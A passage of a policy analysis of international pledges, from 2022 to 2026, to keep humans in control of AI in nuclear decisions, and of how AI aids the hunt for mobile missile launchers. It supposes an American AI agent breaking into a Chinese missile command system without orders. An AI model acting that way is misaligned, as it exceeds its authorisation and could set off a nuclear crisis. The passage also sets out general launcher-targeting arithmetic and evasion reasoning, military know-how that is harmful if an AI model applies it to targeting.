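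The resolution is broader than the working paper in one respect, because it covers whole systems, not only the actions that a government considers critical. Whether it covers intelligence on other states' missiles depends on what counts as part of the command system. In *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis published by RSIS, a research school in Singapore, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani include situational awareness and planning. By their definition, the software that finds a launcher for nuclear planners could fall under the resolution. Humans would then have to control and oversee the software, as under the working paper, and they do so in the test strike.

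The resolution could be read as protecting part of another state's deterrent. The members demand that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, without specifying who must refrain from undermining it. A government whose command system a rival had disabled in a cyberattack could argue that the rival had destroyed the human control that the Assembly wants preserved. The preamble gives this argument some support, since the members mention "exploitation or intrusion" among their concerns. But they mention these as weaknesses of AI systems, and the remedies they propose are all things a state does with its own forces. The argument also would not protect mobile launchers, because the test strike destroys the missiles and leaves the command system intact.

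#### Why the nuclear-armed states did not support it

The final vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favor. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to Mennesson and Harjani.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed the resolution even though they had been promising something very similar since 2022. In their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) after the committee's decision, they complained that the resolution did not do enough to reflect the potential benefits of AI, then repeated the pledge from paragraph 5(vii) in the next sentence. By then Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden, so the American pledge had survived a change of president. The complaint about benefits also suggests that the three states want to keep using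 AI in nuclear command and see no conflict between that and human control.

Russia argued that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly took it up. According to RSIS, China reasoned similarly to the other nuclear-weapon states. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that these governments also wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. That would explain why a state might promise something in its own words but vote against a resolution calling for much the same thing.

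India's delegate told the committee that humans would make any Indian decision to use nuclear weapons. The delegate said India abstained because the concepts needed more discussion, AI might improve nuclear command, and India did not want to stigmatize a whole technology. These remarks come from the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, also abstained and asked for a better balance between risks and opportunities.

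Pakistan argued that the resolution failed to capture the full range of risks where AI and nuclear weapons meet, beyond command and control systems. RSIS does not list these risks, but the use of AI to find and destroy nuclear forces is an obvious one for a country that has to keep its own weapons safe from a larger neighbour. Several supporters were dissatisfied too. Egypt voted in favour but regretted how much the sponsors had conceded in negotiations, only for the nuclear-weapon states to "turn their back" on the result. It wanted attention to AI across the "entire lifecycle" of nuclear weapons. Switzerland thought the text did not address what is specific about human control in the nuclear field.

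Also in December 2025, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with Russia and the United States among the opponents, as the United Nations reported. This resolution led to a meeting of governments and non-governmental organizations in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The resolution is closer to the conventional version of the test strike, since it is not confined to nuclear command. But members only urge one another to address the "opportunities and challenges" of military AI, without ruling out any particular use. The American delegation objected even to that, as a step towards a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

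### The drafts at the 2026 NPT conference

Before the next NPT review conference, some members already wanted the nuclear-weapon states to do more about the potential of AI and offensive cyber capabilities to multiply nuclear risks, according to the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (2024). By the time the conference met in New York in the spring of 2026, human control was one of the more popular proposals. Sethi and Samudra (2026) describe the initial support as unusually broad. It included the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, as well as Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea.

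The proposal reached the negotiating text in the second revision of the draft outcome, where the president of the conference included a call for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapon systems, and for work to reduce the risks of AI. The third revision dropped both calls, leaving only a generic reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, according to Elbahtimy in *One Day To Go*. The sentence that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" moved from the preamble to the first operative paragraph.

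InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts. If so, France, the United Kingdom and the United States were willing to accept language in an NPT document similar to what they had voted against at the General Assembly five months earlier. The NPT wording resembled their own pledge and they could block any addition they disliked, so the two positions are less inconsistent than they look.

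The conference failed anyway, for other reasons. Its president, Do Hung Viet, drafted four versions of the outcome document but decided not to submit the last for adoption, according to L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation*. Viet said a sentence about Iran was a very important reason. The United States insisted on keeping the statement that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to diplomats cited in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

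Consensus on the language in the second revision would have been valuable because Russia and China would have endorsed the same words on human control as the other three nuclear-weapon states, and most of the world's governments could have held all five to them. A state that fears for its launchers would have gained nothing directly, because "human control" in the draft again meant control over a state's own weapons. The table applies the test strike to this draft and to the other texts since 2022.

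| Text | Who supports it | Act it governs | Result of the test strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT working paper, 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Actions critical to informing and executing their own nuclear decisions | Nuclear version complies with the clause; conventional version falls outside it |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | The same actions, for the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use | Nuclear version complies with the clause; conventional version falls outside it |
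| US political declaration, November 2023 version | More than 50 states | Military use of AI in general, with no nuclear clause | Both versions comply if the system is tested, lawful and supervised |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | About 60 states, without China or Russia | Military use of AI in general, plus the working paper's nuclear clause | Both versions comply if humans remain responsible |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | United States | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out the president's decision | Nuclear version complies; conventional version falls outside |
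| General Assembly resolution 80/23, 2025 | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems | Nuclear version complies; conventional version falls outside |
| Second revision of the NPT draft, 2026 | Never adopted | Human control over nuclear weapon systems | Nuclear version would comply; conventional version would fall outside |

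## The Biden–Xi affirmation of 2024 and the Trump–Xi understanding of 2026

China did not join the NPT working paper or the Seoul blueprint. On 16 November 2024, two months after Seoul, it accepted a shorter pledge when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima during an Asia-Pacific summit. According to the White House, they affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

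According to the American account, Donald Trump and Xi went further in 2026, agreeing that no major military operation, nuclear or conventional, should begin without a human involved. Because this understanding covers conventional attacks, which the nuclear pledges leave out, it is the strongest case for thinking that a promise about human control could protect another state's missiles.

### One sentence in Lima

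The White House only outlines how the two governments arrived at the sentence. It lists AI risks among the subjects they had worked on since Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. American and Chinese officials had held a "candid and constructive" dialogue on AI, and each country had co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly.

The Lima meeting, held two months before Biden left office, lasted 90 minutes and also covered Taiwan, trade, drugs and the North Korean troops fighting for Russia. Xi spent much of his opening remarks attacking American export controls on advanced chips and other technology with military uses. The two presidents therefore agreed that humans should control the launch decision while they were still quarrelling over the hardware that military AI needs.

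This was China's first such statement, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important first step towards addressing a long-term strategic risk, which is a fair and modest description.

### Why Lima is narrower than the NPT wording

The working paper covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision about nuclear use, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. The difference matters most when a warning is wrong. Suppose software monitoring early-warning satellites falsely reports 200 incoming missiles, and the president has ten minutes to respond. If the president orders a launch, a human has controlled the decision, which is all the Lima sentence requires. The working paper also requires human control of the step that produced the warning and the steps that carry out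 the order.

The sentence does not commit either government to human control over the information behind the decision. One could argue that control over the decision requires this, because a president with bad information does not really control anything, and either government could sensibly adopt that view. American officials had used the longer formula, which includes "informing", for more than two years and had endorsed it again at Seoul that September, so they knew the wording was available. China may not have been willing to accept the word, or nobody may have pressed for it in a sentence that was meant to be short.

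The omission makes little practical difference to a government worried about its own missiles, because a search for them can continue under human control. But it removes the one word on which such a government could have based an argument.

Biden and Xi also affirmed only a "need" for human control, which is weaker than a promise to maintain it. The American summary does not define control or give either side a way to check on the other.

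Only the next sentence of the summary touches on AI that might find missiles. The two leaders stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner". A well-tested program for finding launchers would meet that standard, as it would the one in the State Department's declaration.

Like the simplest pledges, the Lima affirmation does not rule out the test strike. The nuclear version complies because a leader made the decision, and the affirmation does not cover the conventional version.

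### The Washington summit of September 2026

Xi visited Washington in late September 2026 for a three-day summit with Trump. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also began a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two sides set no binding limits on what either could build or use.

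Xi said at the summit that AI development should always be "under human control", a phrase he would use again in Shenzhen. Earlier that month Trump had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, on why the results were small. She said both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

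The incident channel could still help in a nuclear crisis. Suppose an American AI agent searching for weaknesses in foreign networks breaks into a Chinese missile command system without orders. Chinese officers could easily mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack. With a working channel, Washington could explain what had happened and Beijing might believe it. The channel would not help with a deliberate intrusion, because the state responsible would have no reason to report it. At worst, that state could use the channel to claim falsely that the intrusion was an accident.

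### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the year's Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told the television channel CNBC what they had agreed about military AI. In a Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which here simply means AI:

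- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These would be very different rules in practice. A rule about "any military decisions" would cover even a drone's choice of which of two trucks to follow. The other two versions apply only to something "major", a term Bessent did not define. A rule about launching an operation could also let the machine act on its own once the operation has begun, whereas a ban on autonomy in "major military actions" might apply until the end.

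The "any military decisions" version is also odd because, read literally, it lets AI make the decisions as long as humans are involved. The nuclear pledges keep a human in control of the decision, with the machine at most assisting. Bessent was speaking in an interview and probably did not intend the difference, which is a good reason not to rely much on his exact wording.

A future official who wanted to get around the understanding could also argue that "super intelligence" refers only to systems that surpass human beings, and that a program that marks trucks in satellite images does not qualify. The Trump administration plainly uses the term for AI in general, but a written definition would make that meaning harder to dispute.

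#### The Chinese account

*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an account of the same meeting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, is much less specific. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI, and should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua does not mention military operations or nuclear weapons in that context.

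Xinhua's account also attributes the remark to Xi alone, whereas it says "the two sides agreed" on an action plan for the relationship. The difference in wording may mean little, but Chinese official accounts of summits are carefully drafted, so it could be deliberate.

Trump himself said only that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

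Most likely, the two presidents agreed on a general principle of human control and Bessent put it in the terms he found most impressive. China may instead have agreed to everything he described and seen no need to publicize it. In either case, a government would need something firmer than an American minister's television interview to hold Beijing to the promise.

### The declaration by China, Russia and the United States

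Later on 19 November, Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a meeting, and the three presidents issued a declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, a short preamble followed by four points on reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons. The text does not mention AI.

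In the point on nuclear weapons, the three presidents reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and say that their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The 2026 declaration omits the promise to prevent unauthorized launches and the sentence on de-targeting, both of which were in the five leaders' statement that Xi and Putin signed in January 2022.

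The presidents gave no date for the dialogue and announced no talks on reducing arsenals. Trump has wanted three-way reductions since his first term, but China has always refused on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. Putin told journalists afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the line about nuclear war "positive" but told Reuters that "we need much more than rhetoric". Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, suggested that the declaration belonged in the trash, objecting among other things that the only war it mentions is a nuclear one that has not happened.

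The most useful phrase for defending other states' deterrents is in the preamble, where the three presidents "committed to maintaining strategic stability". Specialists in arms control usually take strategic stability to mean that no side can expect to gain by striking first, which requires that each side's second-strike forces would survive an attack. Read this way, the phrase comes closer to protecting other states' missiles than anything in the Lima or Shenzhen accounts of human control. A state that used AI to hunt a rival's launchers until very few of them were safe would undermine the stability it had promised to maintain, even if officers checked all the results.

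The three governments do not agree on what "strategic stability" means. Trump and Xi had already used the phrase at their summit in Beijing in May 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the two countries define it differently. In Shenzhen, Xi spoke of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and went on to discuss trade, drugs, fraud and Taiwan. There he used the term broadly, to mean good relations. He may also have meant something closer to the specialists' sense before the three-way meeting, when he called for maintaining "global strategic stability" and preventing nuclear war, in remarks carried by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026). But a commitment with several possible meanings and no list of forbidden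 acts gives a worried government very little assurance.

The nuclear version of the test strike would clearly conflict with the line about nuclear war, as it would have with the same line in 2022. The conventional version would conflict only with the general commitment to stability, and the attacker could deny even that by saying its strike had made the world more stable.

### The test strike at Shenzhen

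Bessent's account of the understanding between Trump and Xi deserves the most generous reading, so we assume that both countries have sincerely accepted all three of his versions.

The understanding then covers both versions of the test strike, because an attack meant to destroy another state's nuclear missiles is a major military operation by any definition, whether it uses nuclear or conventional weapons. This closes a gap in the earlier pledges, which would have allowed a machine to select nuclear missiles as targets and attack them with conventional weapons. A state would probably break the understanding if it sent out thousands of armed drones with orders to find and destroy every launcher they could, and left the rest to software.

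But the test strike satisfies all three versions, because humans are involved in the decisions, the AI is not autonomous, and the operation is not launched without a human.

The two governments could make the wording of these statements much stricter, and the test strike would still comply. They could require a general to approve each target, a lawyer to review it, or the president to sign the list. The attacker could do all of these things and still destroy the launchers.

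The understanding might not cover the search for launchers. A state can photograph another's missile bases every day for ten years, and train software to recognize the crews' habits, without conducting a military operation. In the example of 100 launchers, this work raises *f*, the chance of finding a launcher and keeping track of it, from 0.3 to 0.9. Most of the damage to the other side's second-strike capability is therefore done before anyone proposes an attack that a human could refuse.

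The understanding could directly protect another state's nuclear forces in one case. Suppose an armed underwater drone has been following a missile submarine for days. The submarine turns sharply, the drone's software classifies the turn as preparation to fire, and the drone launches a torpedo. No government wanted the attack, but it has destroyed part of a deterrent and may start a nuclear war. Under the "any military decisions" version, a human should have been involved before the drone fired.

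The answer is less clear under the version about launching "major" operations, because firing a single torpedo, jamming one satellite or breaking into one command network is a small action that could have enormous consequences. If the two governments ever write the understanding down, they should define "major" by what is under attack, so that any strike on nuclear forces counts, however few weapons it uses. That would still protect the submarine only from a machine acting alone, because a captain who had been watching the drone's pictures could order the same attack without breaking the promise.

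### What human-control pledges are worth

The best argument for the pledges is that they make a machine less likely to start a nuclear war. Even if a computer with launch authority had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of launching by mistake each year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 30 years would be about 3 percent. Removing that risk benefits every country on the target list and most countries that are not on it.

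The pledges may forbid something no government is planning today, but it is still useful to have made them before a government comes under pressure to do it. The Soviet Union built most of a system for launching nuclear weapons without human control, called Perimetr, and a government under enough pressure might want one again.

The pressure would come mainly from a state's fear for its own deterrent, and the pledges disadvantage the more vulnerable state more, even though both states make the same promise. Suppose an attack leaves a state with 19 launchers, but there is only a 60 percent chance that anyone with authority to use them is alive and in contact with them. That leaves a 40 percent chance that the launchers go unused. A machine that fired them automatically would solve this problem, but with an appalling risk of firing them by mistake. A state that promises to keep humans in control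 gives up that remedy, while its rival gives up nothing that helps it hunt launchers.

The vulnerable state has other remedies. It can build airborne command posts, or authorize officers in advance to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Advance authorization leaves the decision to humans, but to many more of them, some junior and frightened. The state can also plan to fire as soon as it detects an attack, which gives a human perhaps ten minutes to decide. All of these comply with the Lima sentence, and some make an accidental war more likely.

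Pledges of human control do not protect a state's missiles, but they would be easier to keep if those missiles were more likely to survive a first strike. A government confident that it could retaliate has no need to let a machine launch its weapons. Chinese military researchers already worry about whether China's nuclear forces would survive, which gives the United States a selfish reason to care about their survival too.

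#### A shared norm

Supporters also hope that the pledges will create a norm, a standard that governments feel bound to observe even though no treaty requires it. This hope has some basis, because norms work largely through people inside governments who can cite a promise when they object to a proposal. Before Lima, China had not said that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Now that Xi has affirmed this beside an American president, a Chinese general who proposed an automatic launch system would first have to explain why Xi's pledge should not count. Americans who proposed something similar would have the same difficulty.

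Declarations work less well when a violation is invisible. A state that uses a forbidden weapon such as nerve gas leaves victims and samples, but one that quietly changes a setting to let software fire missiles may give no outward sign until the missiles fly. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if cooperative security agreements turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

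The norm also concerns who decides, so a state that hunts another's missiles does not violate it. The norm may even help that state deflect criticism. If China accused the United States of using AI to track its launchers, American officials could truthfully reply that humans make all the decisions, and many listeners would think this answered the complaint. This is a reason to describe the pledges accurately, not to give them up, because a norm against automatic launch is worth having even if some people think it covers more than that.

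#### A slower attack

Requiring human checks might slow an attack and give mobile launchers time to get away. How much time depends on which step of the attack requires a human. If the rule requires a human to be involved when a major operation is launched, one approval could cover the attack on all 100 launchers, and the attacker could obtain it hours before the search enters its final stage. The rule would then cause no delay in that final stage, when the launchers most need time to get away.

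If instead a human must approve each target, the delay is significant. Suppose software flags 100 objects and 20 officers share the checks, which take two minutes each. The work takes ten minutes. In that time, a launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour could move up to 5 kilometres. The area to search would be a circle of about 79 square kilometres, though roads would narrow this down a good deal. A single missile with a conventional warhead, fired at the old position, would almost certainly miss.

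The attacker can easily get around the delay in two ways. It can use 100 officers, which cuts the check to two minutes and shrinks the circle where the launcher could be to about 3 square kilometres. Or it can keep watching the launcher with a drone or satellite while the officers work, so it still knows where the launcher is. The officers also help the attacker by ruling out decoys, and the delay has to make up for that.

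A fixed waiting period would be much more effective. If an attacker had to wait an hour after finding a launcher before firing at it, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. The delay would provide that protection whether a human or a machine checked the images. But militaries are unlikely to accept such a rule for mobile targets, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had followed it.

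Delay before a rival decides whether to attack is more promising, because a leader who has to give the order personally may decide against it. But it helps little once the rival has decided to attack.

#### A first step in talks

Sullivan called Lima an important first step, and others have followed. Between November 2024 and November 2026, the two countries went from one sentence about nuclear decisions to an incident channel, a dialogue on AI and, if Bessent is right, a principle that covers conventional war. They did this despite a change of American president and a bitter dispute over chips. Analysts told CBS News that although the summit produced no breakthrough, the working groups set up in September were important because they could keep disputes from escalating. Officials who already meet regularly can take up a harder subject more easily than officials who have never met.

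The content of these steps is less encouraging than their pace. Each has extended human control to more kinds of weapon or created another place to talk, but none has addressed what one side may do to the other's nuclear forces. If the two governments continued in this direction, they would eventually agree that a human must approve every shot either military fires, but even that agreement would leave their launchers as exposed as before.

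Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he insisted that American laboratories keep their lead over China. He is probably right that the two aims do not conflict. Both governments want their own people in charge of their own weapons, so they lose little by promising it. Giving up a way to find the other side's missiles would sacrifice a military advantage, perhaps a large one for the side with better sensors. This difference may explain why the talks have gone this way, since talks often start with the easiest commitments and sometimes never reach the harder ones.

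American and Chinese experts have put forward proposals in 2026, and Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could usefully agree there on a written version of what Bessent described, with "major" and "involved" defined and a matching Chinese text. The security of each country's missiles fits better in the dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen. That dialogue does not yet have a date or an agenda.

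## Finding hidden missile launchers and submarines

The gap in the human-control pledges matters only if AI can help one state find enough of another's launchers and submarines to weaken that state's second strike. There is some reason to think it can, because air forces had much more success against mobile launchers in 2025 and 2026 than in 1991. But published accounts do not show how much AI contributed, and no state has yet hunted nuclear-armed launchers.

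### Why a moving launcher is hard to hit

A mobile launcher can escape if the attacker takes even a few minutes to fire. At 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres ten minutes after the attacker last saw it, and of about 5,000 square kilometres after an hour. The area grows with the square of the time, so halving the delay cuts the area to search to a quarter.

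These figures are upper bounds, because roads confine a heavy vehicle. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green write in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the Soviet SS-25, a road-mobile intercontinental missile, weighed more than 100 tons and was suited to only certain roads and areas. On a single road without junctions, an hour's drive in either direction would leave the launcher somewhere along an 80-kilometre stretch. That is far easier to search than 5,000 square kilometres, though every junction adds more road to search.

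A mobile launcher can keep moving while the attacker re-aims its missiles and while they fly. A 1988 analysis cited by Long and Green found that the US Air Force could cut the time for re-aiming ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. (Restoring a stored target is much faster.) An intercontinental missile then flies for about half an hour. In those 42 minutes the launcher could travel 28 kilometres, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,500 square kilometres. The attacker must either predict where the launcher will be or fire enough warheads to cover the whole area. A drone already overhead avoids most of this delay, but only if it can survive in the defender's airspace.

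### What AI adds to the search

The most obvious gain is in sorting images, which Maven already does. Allied aircraft looking for German V-1 and V-2 launch sites took more than 1.25 million photographs in eleven months of 1943 and 1944, and staff prepared more than 4 million prints for study, according to *Square Peg in a Round Hole* by the pseudonymous air-power writer secretaryrofdefenserock. Software may let analysts see a launcher minutes, rather than hours, after a satellite passes over it. It does not help if there is no picture because of cloud or because no satellite was overhead.

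Combining sensors may matter more. Suppose a region contains 100 launchers and 100,000 trucks of similar size. Software that spots 95 percent of the launchers and mistakes 1 percent of the trucks for launchers will flag 95 launchers and 1,000 trucks, so fewer than one alert in ten is a launcher. If a second sensor, such as a radio receiver, is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes, about 90 launchers and 10 trucks will set off both.

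That result depends on the two sensors' mistakes being unrelated. A decoy with the shape, heat and radio signals of a launcher can fool both sensors at once. Software can learn to tell decoys from launchers if its developers have enough examples of each, but a state can keep its best decoys hidden until a war begins.

AI can also predict where a launcher will go. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), the Yale political scientist Paul Bracken compares this to the phone apps that American car insurers offer. An app records where a customer drives, how fast, and how many left turns they make. The insurer learns the driver's habits well enough to tell whether a parent or a teenager is at the wheel. Missile crews have habits too, such as preferred roads and refuelling stops, and an attacker who learned them could search a few likely places first. But unlike insurance customers, who agree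 to share their data for a discount, missile crews try to hide theirs, and they may abandon their peacetime routes in a war.

Finally, AI can pass on what it finds very quickly. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports a general's statement that AI cut the time for sending threat intelligence to some American cockpits during the Iran war from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. These were warnings to protect aircrews. If launcher sightings could be sent as quickly, a launcher could move only about 30 metres before the pilot heard of it, rather than 13 to 20 kilometres.

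States can also use AI to hide their launchers and submarines. The researcher Edward Geist argues that AI may make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. In a Hebrew article for Ynet, Israel Wolman (2026) describes decoy targets and AI-altered satellite images that have already appeared in the Iran war. Altered images are more likely to mislead the public, or a government that buys commercial ones, than a state with its own satellites.

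### Iraq, 1991

The search for Iraq's Scud missiles is the usual evidence that hunting mobile launchers fails. Iraq fired 88 conventionally armed Scuds during the Gulf War, from a force of roughly 36 mobile launchers. The American-led coalition controlled the air within days and made about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's missile forces. About 1,000 more sorties went looking for launchers but attacked other targets instead, which presumably explains why Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gives a total of 2,493 sorties.

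Pilots and special forces reported destroying about 100 mobile launchers, nearly three times as many as Iraq probably had. The Defense Intelligence Agency could not afterwards confirm that American aircraft had destroyed any. Most of the reported launchers, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds on the aircraft's sensors, according to the US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*.

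Missile launches are hard to miss, but pilots who saw 42 of them managed to keep sight of the site and attack it in only eight cases. *Square Peg in a Round Hole* also describes a prewar test in which crews of the aircraft that later hunted Scuds had less than an even chance of spotting a launcher, even with its precise coordinates. Better image recognition might have helped them spot launchers, but it would have helped much less under low cloud, where the Iraqis liked to fire.

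Iraq fired 49 missiles in the first ten days and 39 in the following thirty, so its daily rate fell by almost three quarters although the coalition had no confirmed kills. The official American study of the air war attributed the decline to disruption, since crews had to take more care and could not move freely between their stores and firing positions. A fall in launches is therefore weak evidence that launchers have been destroyed, and the same caution applies to the claims about Iran.

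### Soviet missiles in the 1980s

Long and Green think the Scud hunt is weak evidence about nuclear forces. Iraqi crews communicated by landline and courier, so there were very few radio signals to intercept. The coalition had not mapped their firing positions and hiding places before the war. Scuds also weighed less than half as much as an SS-25, and coalition pilots flew cautiously because a conventional Scud was a greater threat to the alliance than to them. Above all, the coalition was using conventional bombs, whereas an attacker with fast nuclear missiles can tolerate much more uncertainty about where a launcher is.

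They argue that a better comparison is the American effort against Soviet mobile missiles. In July 1985 the Reagan administration ordered an urgent program to enable U.S. strategic forces to attack these missiles. The forces had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of them, according to a declassified history of the National Security Agency (NSA).

The program relied heavily on intercepted radio signals. A Soviet launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and their crews might need to radio one another. Satellites could locate a transmission to within several kilometres, which was too imprecise for an accurate attack but could show over the years where the crews tended to go. If the NSA could also read the messages, analysts could work out which place each code name referred to. The next time a crew reported from that place, they would know the launcher's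 exact position. The United States also began to develop a stealthy drone to watch launchers continuously, but the Cold War ended before it was ready.

It is still unclear how well any of this worked. Long and Green collect several hints that the United States located the rail-mobile SS-24 by its radio traffic, and infer that similar methods would probably have worked against the SS-25. But the two pages on the subject in the NSA history are blacked out. The required standard is more informative. It would have left 25 to 50 launchers out of a force of 100, which means American planners were willing to spend heavily on an attack they expected to leave many Soviet missiles intact.

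A crew that avoids the radio, as the Iraqis did, is much harder to find, but its own government may also be unable to reach it quickly or at all. The government could get around this by authorizing the crew in advance to fire, but Long and Green call that dangerous and point out that even states under serious threat have been reluctant to do it.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

By their account, the United States could by then follow mobile missiles on patrol with live video in countries with limited air defences, including Iran. Israel came close to testing this in June 2025. *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), a Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) study, reports that Israel claimed "full aerial superiority" over Iran after a few days of fighting. FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) describes how armed Israeli drones then stayed over the relevant parts of the country around the clock, finding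 launchers and sometimes destroying them shortly before they could fire. In one such case, the Israeli military says, an aircraft found three launchers ready to fire and destroyed them all (IDF, *The IAF Struck Ready-To-Fire Launchers and an Iranian Military Cell*, 2025).

On the fourth day of the war, the Israeli military said it had hit 120 Iranian ballistic missile launchers, a third of the total (Long War Journal, *Israel targets Iranian ballistic missile launchers and infrastructure*, 2025). A day later it estimated that it had destroyed about half (Institute for the Study of War, *Iran Update Special Report, June 18, 2025*). ProPublica, citing interviews with Israeli intelligence officials, puts the final figure at 80 percent.

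These figures are hard to reconcile with Israel's later estimate. If 120 launchers were a third of the force, Iran had about 360, and losing 80 percent would have left it with about 70. Yet when the war resumed eight months later, Israel put the Iranian force at about 470. Israel probably counted some damaged launchers or decoys as destroyed, or underestimated the original force, although Iran may have built or repaired 400 launchers in those eight months.

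#### Counting the survivors in 2026

The second campaign, this time by the United States and Israel together, began on 28 February 2026. In its first days, the missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann wrote for the think tank CEPA that Israel alone claimed more than 300 launchers. He thought the 2025 campaign was arguably the first successful large-scale hunt for launchers, and that the new campaign was repeating its success.

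On 11 March the head of the Israeli military said that about 160 of Iran's roughly 500 launchers still worked, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026). By early April Israel estimated that 20 to 25 percent were left, while American intelligence thought that about half had survived. Israel Hayom's *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (2026) explains that the Americans counted launchers trapped in tunnels under rubble and the Israelis did not.

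Both ways of counting are reasonable, because a launcher behind a blocked entrance cannot retaliate on the day of the attack, but its crew may dig it out later. American intelligence estimated in early May, about a month into a ceasefire, that Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and had regained access to roughly 90 percent of its underground missile sites, according to a New York Times report published in the Oman Observer as *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). The CIA's figure for launchers was about 75 percent.

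Many of the launchers therefore survived because the attackers could not destroy them, even though they knew where the bases were. The Pentagon was short of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia, so it often sealed the tunnel entrances instead. In the survivor arithmetic, better search had raised *f*, but *k* stayed low for launchers underground. A nuclear attacker would have had more powerful weapons to use against the tunnels.

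Iran's deep and duplicated tunnels also made it nearly impossible for the attackers to assess the damage fully, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Although the two allied governments dominated Iran's skies, their estimates of the share of launchers that survived ranged from 20 to 75 percent between early April and early May. Some of that range reflects repairs and different definitions, but a leader planning to disarm a nuclear state could not confidently act on such estimates.

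The uncertainty remained in November, when American intelligence estimated that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, with low confidence because they are so hard to track (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles*, 2026). A Western official thinks Iran is making up to 50 more a month, about half its prewar rate (Croucher, *How Iran can still build missiles*, 2026).

#### What AI did

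AI's general role in the American campaign is well documented. American forces used Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude added as a reasoning layer, to help strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US Central Command, said AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute.

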